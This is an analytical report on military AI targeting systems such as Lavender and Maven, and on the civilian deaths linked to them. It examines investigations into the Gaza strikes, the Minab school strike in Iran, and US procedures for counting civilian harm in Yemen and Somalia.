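Later reporting has revealed more about the demand for targets than about the checks. In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. Anadolu Agency's summary of the investigation, *İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze Şeridi'ndeki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale* (2026), recounts that 48 hours into the attacks, chief of staff Herzi Halevi told the cabinet that the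 army had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. Halevi answered that these were the approved targets, and Netanyahu said he didn't care about targets and wanted buildings flattened. By the 35th day, the army had announced that it had struck 15,000 targets.

If Ben Daniel's argument is right, wrong marks are also harder to find afterwards. Each strike would have its own target and approval on record, but an investigator might be unable to tell which approvals followed a real examination. An expert analysis discussed in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026) concluded that Lavender violates international humanitarian law.

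### The army's own record of dead fighters

+972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, a 2025 joint investigation with Local Call and The Guardian, reports figures from a classified Israeli intelligence database that names members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad and records which of them are dead. In May 2025 the database held 47,653 names. The army considered 7,330 of these people certainly dead and 1,570 probably dead, 8,900 in all. Gaza's Health Ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths by then. If both counts include every dead fighter, about 83 percent of the dead were civilians.

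The true share could be lower, because the database omits people who fought without belonging to either group and fighters whom the army killed but couldn't name. It could also be higher, because the Health Ministry's count probably misses many deaths.

The 83 percent does not measure how often Lavender was wrong. One of the six officers described a typical case as one Hamas member at home with ten civilians. If a strike killed everyone in that house, 91 percent of the dead would be civilians, even though the mark was correct. Many people also died in ground fighting or in attacks unrelated to Lavender.

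The 90 percent figure implied 33,300 correct marks, which is more than the pre-war estimates of the number of militants in Hamas's military wing. However, the database lists 34,973 Hamas operatives and 12,702 from Islamic Jihad, so 33,300 correct marks are at least possible. Some of those listed may have joined during the war, when US intelligence estimates that Hamas recruited 15,000 people.

The army could test Lavender directly by checking the people it marked against these names. Sources said the database draws on documents captured from the groups, though the journalists couldn't verify this. If the sources are right, the database offers a different kind of evidence from phone records, unless analysts have also added names from Lavender. A marked person who isn't in the database would be a good candidate for review. No one has published such a comparison.

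According to the same investigation, the army's Southern Command had estimated that about 17,000 militants were dead without having a list of their names. A security official confirmed that early figures relied largely on commanders' reports of how many terrorists they had killed. In one case a battalion in Rafah killed around 100 Palestinians and recorded them all as terrorists, although an officer in the battalion testified that all but two had been unarmed.

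In its first response to the investigation, the military confirmed that it counts dead militants and did not dispute the figures. Three weeks later, it asked to rephrase its response and called the figures incorrect, without explaining further. It added that it relies partly on bomb damage assessment. The six officers had said that the army abandoned this kind of check for junior targets, at least early in the war.

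### How Israel investigates strikes

Families, aid organisations, journalists and soldiers can report suspected violations to the Military Prosecution, part of the corps led by the Military Advocate General, the army's chief lawyer. Prosecutors can close the file, order a criminal investigation or refer the matter to commanders for discipline. Allegations of looting or abusing detainees often go straight to criminal investigators, but allegations about strikes usually don't. The IDF's *Addressing Alleged Misconduct in the Context of the War in Gaza* (2024) explains that harm to civilians usually does not by itself suggest a crime, because it may result from a lawful operation.

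Prosecutors send most of these cases to the General Staff's Fact-Finding and Assessment Mechanism, which the army set up during the 2014 Gaza war. Just Security's *Expert Backgrounder*, whose author advised the commission that recommended reform, describes it as separate from operational units, led by a major general and staffed by specialists in fields such as intelligence, targeting and weapons. The mechanism establishes what happened, with advice from a legal officer, and passes its findings to the military's lawyers, who decide whether to open a criminal investigation. But Drop Site News' *There Have Only Been 3 Criminal Indictments Against Israeli Soldiers* quotes leaked comments by an Israeli Justice Ministry official, who wrote that the mechanism should include experts in law and investigation but in practice mostly doesn't.

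Soldiers must cooperate with the mechanism, and its findings are privileged. The privilege encourages soldiers to be candid, and one purpose of the inquiries is to improve procedures. The Israeli human rights group Yesh Din objects that investigators can't use the interviews in a later prosecution, and that soldiers have time to coordinate their stories. Investigators may still gather the same facts independently. But if the mechanism found a recurring cause of wrong marks, the privilege could keep outsiders from ever learning of it.

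Few cases have gone beyond this stage. The figures below come from Yesh Din's monitoring, its freedom-of-information requests, and +972 Magazine's *Israel’s military ‘justice’ system is working exactly as intended*, written by a member of its staff:

| | 2014 to October 2023 | War from October 2023, as of August 2024 | The same war, as of August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents referred | 664 | 1,456 | at least 1,456 |
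| Reviews completed | not reported | 11 | about 150 |
| Criminal investigations after review | 41 | 2 | 4 known |
| Convictions after review | 1 | 0 | none known |

Drop Site News reports that in the earlier period the military closed 542 of the 664 incidents without a criminal investigation. The only person convicted was a tank commander who had authorised fire that killed a farmer in 2021. He received 30 days of military work, comparable to community service. The International Commission of Jurists (2022) describes a similar pattern after the 2014 war. By August 2018, 500 complaints about 360 incidents had led to 31 criminal investigations. Only one of those investigations led to convictions, of three soldiers for looting.

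Most of the criminal investigations since October 2023 have bypassed the mechanism. Official totals for August 2024 differ, with 60 in the freedom-of-information replies and 74 in a military publication. Forty-five of the 60 concerned the deaths of detainees. By August 2026, according to Just Security, prosecutors had indicted ten soldiers and won two convictions, one for theft and one for mistreating detainees. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF indicted a 'fair number' of soldiers over Gaza conduct* reports that the military's legal chief spoke of a "fair number" of indictments, but the IDF had not clarified the number or the charges.

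The mechanism's guidelines allow 30 days for an initial review. In August 2026 the military announced decisions on five incidents that had occurred about a year and a half to nearly three years earlier. The Jerusalem Post's *Rollout of IDF alleged Gaza war crimes probe delayed again, source unclear* attributes one postponement to apparent pressure from outside the military's legal division.

These decisions show that the mechanism can trace how soldiers came to mistake civilians for fighters. The IDF's *Criminal Investigation Decisions Regarding 5 Incidents* (2026) says troops saw a gunman on a World Central Kitchen aid truck in April 2024 and concluded that Hamas had taken over the convoy. They tracked its vehicles for about half an hour, tried and failed to reach the charity, and killed seven of its workers. The military removed two officers from their posts and reprimanded three others.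 Prosecutors found serious failures but no reasonable suspicion of a crime.

In February 2024 troops fired a shell into a Médecins Sans Frontières building, killing two women. The troops lacked up-to-date information identifying the building as the charity's. Prosecutors again declined to open a criminal investigation and told commanders to consider disciplinary measures. An honest mistake may well not be a crime, but prosecutors didn't explain in their published decision why the information hadn't reached the troops, or whether the troops' information also omitted other protected sites.

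Prosecutors opened criminal investigations into two of the incidents. In one, fire killed five-year-old Hind Rajab, six of her relatives and two paramedics. In the other, soldiers killed fifteen people, including medical workers, in Tel al-Sultan. Prosecutors closed the fifth case, the deaths of two people in a Médecins Sans Frontières convoy.

The military's account of the five incidents mentions neither a target list nor targeting software. All five involved aid workers, medics or a child whose death drew international attention. A family whose son died at home because he carried a militant's old phone probably wouldn't know that Lavender had marked him. They could report that a strike had killed civilians, but the IDF says that usually isn't enough to raise suspicion of a crime.

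## The investigation of the Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, a US attack destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city near the Strait of Hormuz. The school stood next to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. Reporters have traced the school's wrong marking as a target back through more than a decade of US records, which no outsider has done for anyone marked by Lavender. Their evidence comes mostly from unnamed officials who know about an unpublished Pentagon investigation.

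According to the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), bombs began falling on Tehran around 9:40 a.m., and the school's staff phoned parents to ask them to collect their children early. Some pupils were still waiting when the missiles arrived. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* describes satellite images that show at least six precise strikes inside the naval compound and a seventh that appears to have hit the school directly.

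The missile that hit the school probably struck the point it was aimed at. The New York Times (2026) reported that officers at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). The Washington Post (2026) also traced the strike to a probable intelligence error. President Trump at first blamed Iran, but Just Security notes that the United States is the only country in the conflict known to operate Tomahawks, the type of cruise missile filmed hitting the base that day.

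### The number of dead

Counts of the dead range from 156 to almost 200. The lowest is the Minab prosecutor's final count, reported in Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian harm, searched open sources for months and identified 157 people by name. Several higher counts come from Iranian state media, including the one in Cohen's CNN article, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Femena, a women's rights organisation, gives another count in its introduction to Mohammadi's *The Children of Minab* (2026).

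| Who gives the count | Total dead | Children or pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Minab prosecutor | 156 | 120 |
| Airwars | 157 to 168 | at least 123 |
| Iranian state media, according to the Associated Press | 168 | not given |
| Femena | 168 | 110 |
| Newswav | 175 | not given |
| Iranian state media, according to Cohen | 182 | 168 |
| Bloomberg, June 2026 | almost 200 | 120 |

The figure of 168 children may be a misreading of the overall total of 168. Airwars and the prosecutor worked separately, as far as anyone knows, and their counts are close. Both include 26 school staff, and the prosecutor's total also includes an unborn child.

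### How a naval base became a school

In 2013 the school building and the base were part of one compound. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says satellite images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance to the school. An outdoor play area is visible from 2017, according to Newswav, and a nearby clinic gained its own wall between 2022 and 2024. The school was also easy to find online. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* documents its website, and Albergotti says a scan of Iranian business listings also turned it up.

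The blog post *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets* offers a plausible account of why the US records didn't change. The DIA's target database gives each installation an identifying number. The blogger assumes that analysts gave the whole compound one number while all of it was military, and that the school building kept its military status after Iran fenced it off. If so, the building was marked as military because nobody divided the old entry, not because anyone decided that a school was a military target.

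The school was one of more than 30 with the same name that served families close to the Revolutionary Guard or other state institutions, and some of its pupils were the children of officers who worked at the base next door. Even new intelligence about who came and went might therefore have seemed to support the old description.

### The analyst's note

The first known chance to correct the entry came in 2019. ИноСМИ's *Обо всем знали* (2026), a Russian translation of a Bloomberg report by Katrina Manson, recounts that an intelligence analyst studying possible future targets in Iran noticed that a site listed as a naval base now contained a school. The analyst recorded this in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool was not connected to the official target database, and the information never reached commanders. The New York Times had reported earlier that the analyst also told one person.

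The Decoder credits the same findings to the Los Angeles Times but says the DIA gave its response to Bloomberg. The Los Angeles Times and Bloomberg probably carried the same article, so they shouldn't count as separate sources. The Associated Press provides some independent confirmation. A US official told its reporters that one analyst had identified the school as early as seven years before, but that this information had not reached enough intelligence and military staff. The people who developed the target did not know the building was a school.

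### MIDB and its delayed successor

The official target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual updates. The DIA oversees it and is supposed to replace it with MARS, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System, which would use machine learning to automate more of the work. MARS is years behind schedule. The Decoder reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

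Updating a large target list by hand is slow. Manson's sources, in the ИноСМИ translation, said that in the mid-2010s some target data for low-priority areas such as Syria was 10 to 20 years out of date, and that intelligence staff worked double shifts and weekends to correct it. When relations with North Korea deteriorated in 2017, the intelligence agencies began updating several thousand outdated targets there, and the critical updates took more than a year. At a similar pace, updating a list of 13,000 targets, the number US forces struck in Iran, would take several years.

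The military also had trouble finding people to do this work. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the reporters that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely fill the posts. When Bloomberg asked about the flaws in MIDB and the delay to MARS, a DIA spokesperson did not address them directly and instead emphasized the thoroughness of the agency's analysts.

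Finishing MARS on time might not have saved the school, because the new system would also have needed a connection to the tool that held the 2019 note or another way to detect the change. An unpublished April 2026 revision of the Pentagon's targeting doctrine, seen by Bloomberg, calls on everyone involved in targeting to share standardised intelligence and stop relying on local databases. But it says nobody has found a single technical solution.

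### Repeated reviews and old pictures

After 2019, US staff checked the site several more times and left the entry unchanged. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Tim Kaine (2026) wrote that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". These reviews added little evidence because each reviewer apparently started from the same mistaken description.

The targeting staff also used satellite pictures that nobody had updated for seven years, according to The New York Times. The age of the pictures can't be the whole explanation, because images from 2019 would already have shown the fence, the second entrance and the play area, which had all been there for at least a year. Only the wall around the clinic was too recent to appear. The staff therefore either didn't examine the pictures closely or assumed the building was military when they interpreted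 them. Albergotti's sources said reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the site unless they compared newer pictures with older ones.

If Central Command still followed the 2015 limits on the age of imagery for casualty estimates, its analysts should have had recent pictures of the compound. It isn't publicly known whether they did, or whether anyone used those pictures to question whether the compound was a valid target.

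### Warnings before the attack

Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated alerts to verify outdated intelligence about sites in Iran, and that senior commanders went ahead without verifying it. According to Consortium News' *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (2026), two of the sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", because they did not want to delay the target lists at the start of the war. Analysts had been unable to update everything in time. Central Command did not respond to The New Arab's request for comment on this account.

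Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but The Decoder says nobody has established whether it requested vetting, the optional check by the intelligence agencies, for the school. One former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip that step before the first day of a new campaign. Shanahan said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence.

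CNN's report suggests that commanders skipped at least the repeat checks that the alerts called for, though the agencies may have vetted the site many years earlier, perhaps when it was still part of a base. A new round of vetting would have given imagery specialists from another agency a chance to notice the fence. It might also have reached the analyst who wrote the 2019 note, or a colleague who had read it. But the agencies might instead have read the same folder and agreed with it.

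The final review, a day or two before the strike, would have been the last chance. The military experts who spoke to Albergotti didn't know whether anyone had asked for a computer to compare old and new images.

### What Central Command expected of Maven

In September 2026 Bloomberg published a longer investigation based on interviews with Pentagon officials who knew about the internal inquiry. *Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026) summarises it for the Ukrainian magazine Focus. The officials blamed mistaken intelligence, old satellite images and too much trust in Maven. Maven draws on more than 150 sources, and some Central Command staff expected it to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence by itself.

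Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software caused the strike. This is a reasonable account of who maintained the faulty record, since the DIA kept MIDB. But the reply leaves open what Palantir and the Pentagon had told users about Maven's limits. A person who sees 150 sources combined on one screen could easily assume the software has checked them against one another.

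Bloomberg's sources also blamed cuts to the teams that work to reduce civilian harm, including one at Central Command that went from ten people to one. The command's spokesman denied that only one person had that job, according to TribLive.

### Whether people or software failed

In March former military officials told Albergotti that the people who compile target lists were to blame. They said analysts had missed changes in the satellite images, and had either overlooked public information about the school or failed to enter it in the database. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can take in far more information than human analysts, and that even an internet search might have prevented the strike. Just Security also reported that officials considered an error by an AI-assisted system unlikely.

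September accounts of the official inquiry put more weight on AI, and some headlines went further than the findings. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), for example, lists flawed intelligence, old images and staff cuts alongside overreliance on AI. No official is reported to have said that Maven first identified the school as a military site. Maven almost certainly could not have done so, because the compound had been in the target database for well over ten years and Project Maven began only in 2017.

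Overreliance on AI is a human failure, so the two explanations are compatible. Staff who believe the software will catch outdated records have less reason to look for them. Bloomberg's sources said some Central Command staff held this belief, but they did not say that the officers who reviewed the school did, or that those officers would have looked more carefully without Maven. The entry had also remained after several reviews by people, some of which probably took place before Central Command relied so heavily on Maven.

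AI that can compare ten years of images could have caught the error only if someone had run it on the old entries. The school was a fixed site, and the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets.

CNN's report of ignored alerts makes the question harder to settle. If the alerts were visible in Maven, the staff were right to expect warnings about old data, and commanders failed by disregarding them. If the alerts appeared only in a different program, officers working in Maven may never have seen them and may have taken the lack of a warning as a sign that the data was current. The public accounts don't make clear which program showed the alerts. The investigators could presumably find out from the software's logs.

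In November, former officials offered another explanation in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). They said the AI systems had largely worked as programmed, but the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, said the military mainly uses these systems to produce as many valuable targets as possible.

US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Reviewing 1,000 targets for half an hour each would take 500 hours, which 32 analysts could manage in two eight-hour shifts. Half an hour might have been enough to notice a fence or search for the school online, though not to resolve every doubt. The pace of the war may explain mistakes with targets that turned up during the fighting, but it is a weaker explanation for a mistake with a fixed site that the military had been able to examine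 for years.

### The unpublished investigation

The military discovered its mistake quickly. Analysts completed the first two stages of the battle damage assessment, the standard review of a strike's effects, within a week, and Cohen reports that the findings indicated US responsibility. One source told CNN that officials "knew within days how the mistake happened". Analysts don't ordinarily check whether a target was marked correctly as part of this assessment, but in this case Iran was already announcing that a school had been hit, and video of the rubble was circulating worldwide.

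In the third stage, analysts, usually from the DIA, study all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. Cohen's sources said they almost always do this after a notable strike, but by early July nobody had ordered it for Minab. The sources suggested that senior leaders feared embarrassment. A year earlier, a third-stage assessment had contradicted Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme, and Hegseth later fired the DIA's director. A US official gave CNN a different reason, saying the Pentagon intended its separate investigation to replace the third stage, because the case needed someone independent of the agencies involved.

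The head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, appointed an Air Force general from outside the command to lead that investigation. The general submitted the findings in April, and Central Command has been reviewing them since. The official who spoke to CNN said the review was delayed because the failures were complex and went back years. Other sources said the command allowed only a handful of officers to see what the investigators had learned from interviews. Commanders were still ordering strikes on Iran at the time and could have used that information to look for similar errors in their own target lists.

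Members of Congress have tried to obtain the findings. Democratic senators gave the administration a week to disclose them, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026), published on 13 July. Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Senate's armed services and intelligence committees, told the Associated Press that he expected a full report.

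Kaine's letter followed on 24 July, with seven questions to be answered by 14 August. He first asked how analysts can formally report doubts about a target and how the military then reviews that target. His third question was why the school had stayed on the list for years after the warning. The other four concerned the investigation's release date, its stage of review, the people who still had to approve it and the criteria they were using. No reply had become public by early December 2026.

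The two procedural questions don't depend on the investigation, and the Pentagon could probably answer them without revealing anything secret about Minab. The answers would show whether the 2019 analyst ignored an existing procedure or had none to follow. If the analyst ignored a procedure, the remedy might be training or enforcement. If there was no procedure, other analysts may have left similar notes about other sites in places where no targeting officer will see them.

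In May Cooper promised to make the findings public once the investigation was finished. In October Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until at least after the 3 November midterm elections, although it had been almost complete for months. As of early December, the Pentagon had apparently not published it. After a US drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility and explain what had happened.

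The United States has not formally accepted responsibility for Minab. Cooper has testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. Trump said in July that old intelligence or a mistake might "possibly" have been involved, but doubted that any report could be conclusive. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) describes the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions. A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, a finding the State Department dismissed as not credible.

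### Changes to Maven and to target reviews

The military began changing its procedures before publishing any findings. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, reports that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the software. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. Central Command has also added more publicly available information to its targeting process and strengthened the rules for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

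Several of these changes closely match the failures at Minab. A comparison with public information could have found the school's website, and a check for inconsistencies could have flagged a play area inside what was supposed to be a naval base. But the published descriptions don't include test results, so outsiders can't tell how many wrong marks the new version finds or how often it raises false alarms.

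Pentagon officials acknowledge that Maven can't correct outdated information in the authoritative databases. It also can't remove a target by itself. If Maven flags a building as a probable school, people still have to stop the strike and correct the building's entry in MIDB. If they only stop the strike, the building remains a military site in the official record, and another planner may later select it again. The analyst's 2019 warning failed in much the same way because it stayed in a tool that could not change the target database.

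Letting software rewrite the official record is risky because it could mistakenly relabel a school as a naval base, and the error would reach every command that used the database. But if people must make the corrections, the new flags will add work for analysts who were already unable to update all the Iranian targets before the war. Commanders also have to act on the flags. According to CNN's sources, commanders had received warnings about old intelligence before the strike on Minab and approved the targets anyway.

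## What counts of civilian harm after strikes can reveal

Video of the destroyed school in Minab spread worldwide within days, but most strikes get far less attention. The US military mainly uses civilian harm assessments to find out whether a strike hurt civilians. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, sets out the procedure in *DoDI 3000.17* (2023). The instruction is still in force and applies to every US operation, including secret ones.

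### How an assessment works

Anyone can report civilian harm. Military units must do so, and each regional command must let the public report it online. The reports go to the command's civilian harm assessment cell, whose staff have expertise in intelligence, weapons and the local language and culture. A report needs to indicate when and where something happened, that people may have been hurt, and that US forces may have been responsible. If any of this is missing, the cell should try to get it from whoever sent the report.

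Suppose a Somali woman reports that an airstrike killed her brother, a farmer. Staff first compare the date and place with the command's records of its operations. If no operation matches, they can recommend dropping the case. Otherwise they carry out the assessment, using aircraft video, planning records, intelligence, news reports, social media and, where possible, interviews with witnesses. The assessors must not have been directly involved in the strike, but they may work for the same command, and its commander or a delegate approves the result or sends it back.

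The standard of proof is "more likely than not". Assessors should accept a claim if they have reason to believe that a US operation killed or injured civilians and the other evidence doesn't give them stronger reason to doubt it. They don't need video or satellite images to do so. Accepting a claim doesn't imply that anyone broke the law.

A command can reject a claim if it concludes that US forces did not carry out the strike, that the strike hurt nobody, or that the people it hurt were not civilians. The last ground is a particular problem for people who were wrongly marked. If the target file wrongly describes the farmer as a militant, assessors may rely on it to reject his sister's claim, and the rejection then becomes another record that appears to confirm the error. Her claim has the best chance if assessors talk to neighbours or others who knew him.

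A strike on a wrongly marked building can go unassessed. Commands must assess possible casualties, but each commander decides when damage to a civilian building calls for an assessment. If the school in Minab had been empty, Central Command might not have had to assess the strike. Commands may also assess a series of operations together, which can produce a total number of deaths without linking any of them to a particular target.

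A command has to reopen a case if new information could change the result. US Africa Command reopened its case on an April 2018 airstrike near El Burr, Somalia, in which it had admitted killing a woman and a child. The Intercept (2020) reported that these were the only civilian casualties the command had acknowledged from hundreds of airstrikes and raids over more than a decade. According to the Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026), civil society organisations later sent more information. Staff re-examined the video with new methods, interviewed more people and concluded in 2025 that the strike had also killed a teenage boy. The department didn't explain whether the command had previously taken him for a fighter or had failed to notice him.

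### Official and outside counts in Yemen

The annual report that Congress requires gives outsiders a rough way to measure how much the official process misses. For 2025, the Department of War acknowledged 153 civilian deaths and 243 injuries, all from three airstrikes in Yemen. The strikes were part of a seven-week campaign against the Houthis, the Iranian-backed group that controls much of the country's north. Human Rights Watch (2026) notes that 18 other incidents were still under investigation, 15 in Yemen and three in Somalia.

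Three outside organisations counted more deaths in the same campaign. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) counts at least 224. The Yemen Data Project, which tracks air raids in the country, counts at least 238, and The Intercept's *Total Whitewash* (2026) reports the project's figure for injuries. Mwatana for Human Rights' *Deaths and Human Costs of U.S. Airstrikes on Civilian Populations in Yemen* (2026) has the lowest of the three counts. Mwatana's staff visited several strike sites and interviewed 59 survivors, relatives, witnesses and others for the study, which also covers earlier US strikes.

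| Who gives the count | Civilians killed | Civilians injured | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of War | 153 | 243 | 3, with 15 still open |
| Mwatana for Human Rights | 208 | 341 | not given |
| Airwars | at least 224 | not given | at least 30 |
| Yemen Data Project | at least 238 | 467 | not given |

The department has acknowledged 64 to 74 percent of the deaths that outside organisations found, but it has accepted only 3 incidents where Airwars found at least 30, or about a tenth. The shares differ so much because two very large strikes, on the port of Ras Isa and on a migrant detention centre in Saada, account for 148 of the 153 acknowledged deaths. Without those two strikes, the official count is five deaths and Airwars' minimum is roughly 70. The number of incidents matters more for finding wrong marks, because each incident could come from a different mistaken entry on a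 target list.

Where the military has accepted an incident, its figures are close to Airwars'. It counted 80 deaths at Ras Isa, where Airwars counted at least 84, and five in a strike in Sanaa, where Airwars had initially counted three or four. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from incidents that the military hasn't accepted or finished assessing.

The department argues that outside organisations can lack its planning data and intelligence, and that interviews and media reports alone may be incomplete or wrong. This is a fair objection in a country where the Houthis control much of the information and have reason to describe dead fighters as civilians. But Mwatana also had evidence that the military lacked. For all three strikes, the military relied on intelligence, images and public sources, and it interviewed no witnesses and visited no sites because the area was contested. Its table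 also lists 68 people killed and 47 injured in the Saada strike, but the text below mistakenly reverses the numbers. The total of 153 deaths matches the table.

The two-reviewer method for estimating undiscovered errors doesn't work here because the counts aren't independent. Airwars referred all three accepted incidents to the military. Multiplying Airwars' 30 incidents by the military's 3 and dividing by the overlap of 3 gives 30 again, so the calculation can't show how many incidents both Airwars and the military missed.

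Earlier reviews found similar weaknesses. In 2020 Airwars estimated that the true number of civilian deaths in Somalia could be as much as 6,800 percent higher than the two deaths Africa Command had admitted. The New York Times obtained more than 1,300 confidential Pentagon assessments of strikes in Iraq and Syria, and reported in 2021 that investigators had rarely visited the sites or interviewed survivors. The research organisations RAND and CNA, in *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures*, found that the department sometimes gave studying harm after a strike lower priority than trying to prevent it. Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett (2026) write in *From Promise to Peril* that repeated mass-casualty incidents pushed the Pentagon to adopt a reform plan in 2022, which led to the present instruction.

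### What the acknowledged strikes have in common

Counting the dead doesn't establish whether the target was wrongly marked. The strike in Sanaa hit the home of a sheikh who may have belonged to the Houthis. Local sources said it injured him and killed at least three of his children. If he was a fighter, the mark was correct and the children were bystanders. At Ras Isa, most of the dead worked at the port. The US military apparently meant to hit the port, so the dispute is over whether the attack was lawful. Human Rights Watch has called it an apparent war crime.

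The Saada strike looks most like a case of civilians wrongly marked as targets. It killed and injured dozens of Ethiopian migrants and, according to an Amnesty International investigation described by The Intercept, no combatants. Thompson and her co-authors point out that the Saudi-led coalition had caused an outcry by bombing the same complex a few years earlier, so the US military had reason to know who was inside.

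The department describes all three in the same words, as air strikes "against a declared hostile force in an area of armed conflict". It gives no cause for any of the deaths, although its own instruction lists finding the causes of harm as one purpose of an assessment. An outsider reading the annual report could not tell that the incidents may have involved three different problems.

A count of civilian harm also omits people whom officials do not classify as civilians. According to The Intercept, US forces killed more than 120 people in 2025 in attacks on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. The administration calls them "narcoterrorists", and the department recorded no civilian casualties from these attacks. Yet a senior officer said in a classified briefing that some of the people killed in the first attack might have been victims of human trafficking. If so, they were wrongly marked,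 and a review that relied on the official count of zero would not find the mistake.

### One investigation in Iran

The gap is probably much larger for the 2026 war with Iran. In May, Admiral Cooper told senators that there was "one active civilian casualty investigation from the 13,629 munitions" used there. That investigation concerned Minab. Airwars had recorded reports of civilian harm every day from the start of the war to the first ceasefire 39 days later, and a US official who spoke to The Intercept expected hundreds of cases.

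Cooper's figure may leave out incidents that Central Command was assessing at the time. The instruction distinguishes assessments from investigations, which are more detailed inquiries that a commander can order in addition to an assessment or instead of one. Cooper also counted munitions, and a single strike can use several.

In the Yemen campaign, a rough comparison, the military had accepted or was still assessing 18 incidents after more than 1,000 strikes. At the same ratio, the 13,000 targets that US forces struck in the first 38 days of the Iran war would produce about 230 incidents. The real number could be far from this, because the two campaigns hit different kinds of places and a struck target isn't quite the same unit as a strike. Even so, one investigation would be a very small share of the incidents.

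Official figures for Iran may take a long time. The Pentagon sent Congress its 2025 report in August 2026, and one official expected the backlog of cases to last several years. In the meantime, the Department of War's *Credible Information for Public Communications Regarding Casualty and Fatality Figures* (2026) forbids staff from citing as authoritative any figures from designated terrorist organisations, government bodies they control, or sources that rely on them. If no credible figures are available, officials must say that the department can't provide an assessment. The rule covers public statements, so assessors may still consider a report from a Houthi-run hospital. Caution about such figures is reasonable because armed groups do manipulate them. But where a designated group governs, local officials may hold the only complete lists of the dead.

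### Somalia before and after Maven

Researchers can also ask whether harm changed when the military began using AI. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, tried this for Somalia, where, according to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, the software arrived in December 2017. It was then a set of image-recognition programs that searched drone footage for people and vehicles. Airwars and The Intercept published the study jointly, and Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises its figures. The deaths per strike below follow from them:

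| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the rise in deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

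The rise in the share of strikes that hurt civilians could be due to chance. The figures imply about 9 such strikes in the first period and a little over 30 in the second. With numbers this small, a difference in share this large would appear roughly one time in five even if the underlying risk had not changed.

The main difficulty is that the rules for strikes changed at nearly the same time as Maven arrived. Shortly before its arrival, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Commanders had previously needed near certainty that the target was present and that the strike would not harm civilians. The administration relaxed those requirements, let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and relied more on private contractors. Each of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm from each one, even without Maven.

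Maven may also have contributed to the increase in strikes, since finding more targets was one of its aims. If so, comparing deaths per strike would understate its effect, because some of the 89 additional strikes would not have happened without it. The comparison also depends on consistent record-keeping. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* says that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019. A change of monitor partway through the second period could have affected how many incidents were recorded.

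Manson reports that the first Maven models detected objects with less than 30 percent accuracy in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and sometimes less than 10 percent. They may have been more accurate in Somalia, because the developers first trained them on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. These figures also don't measure how often the models wrongly marked civilians, because accuracy also falls when a model misses an object such as a truck, which doesn't put a civilian on a target list.

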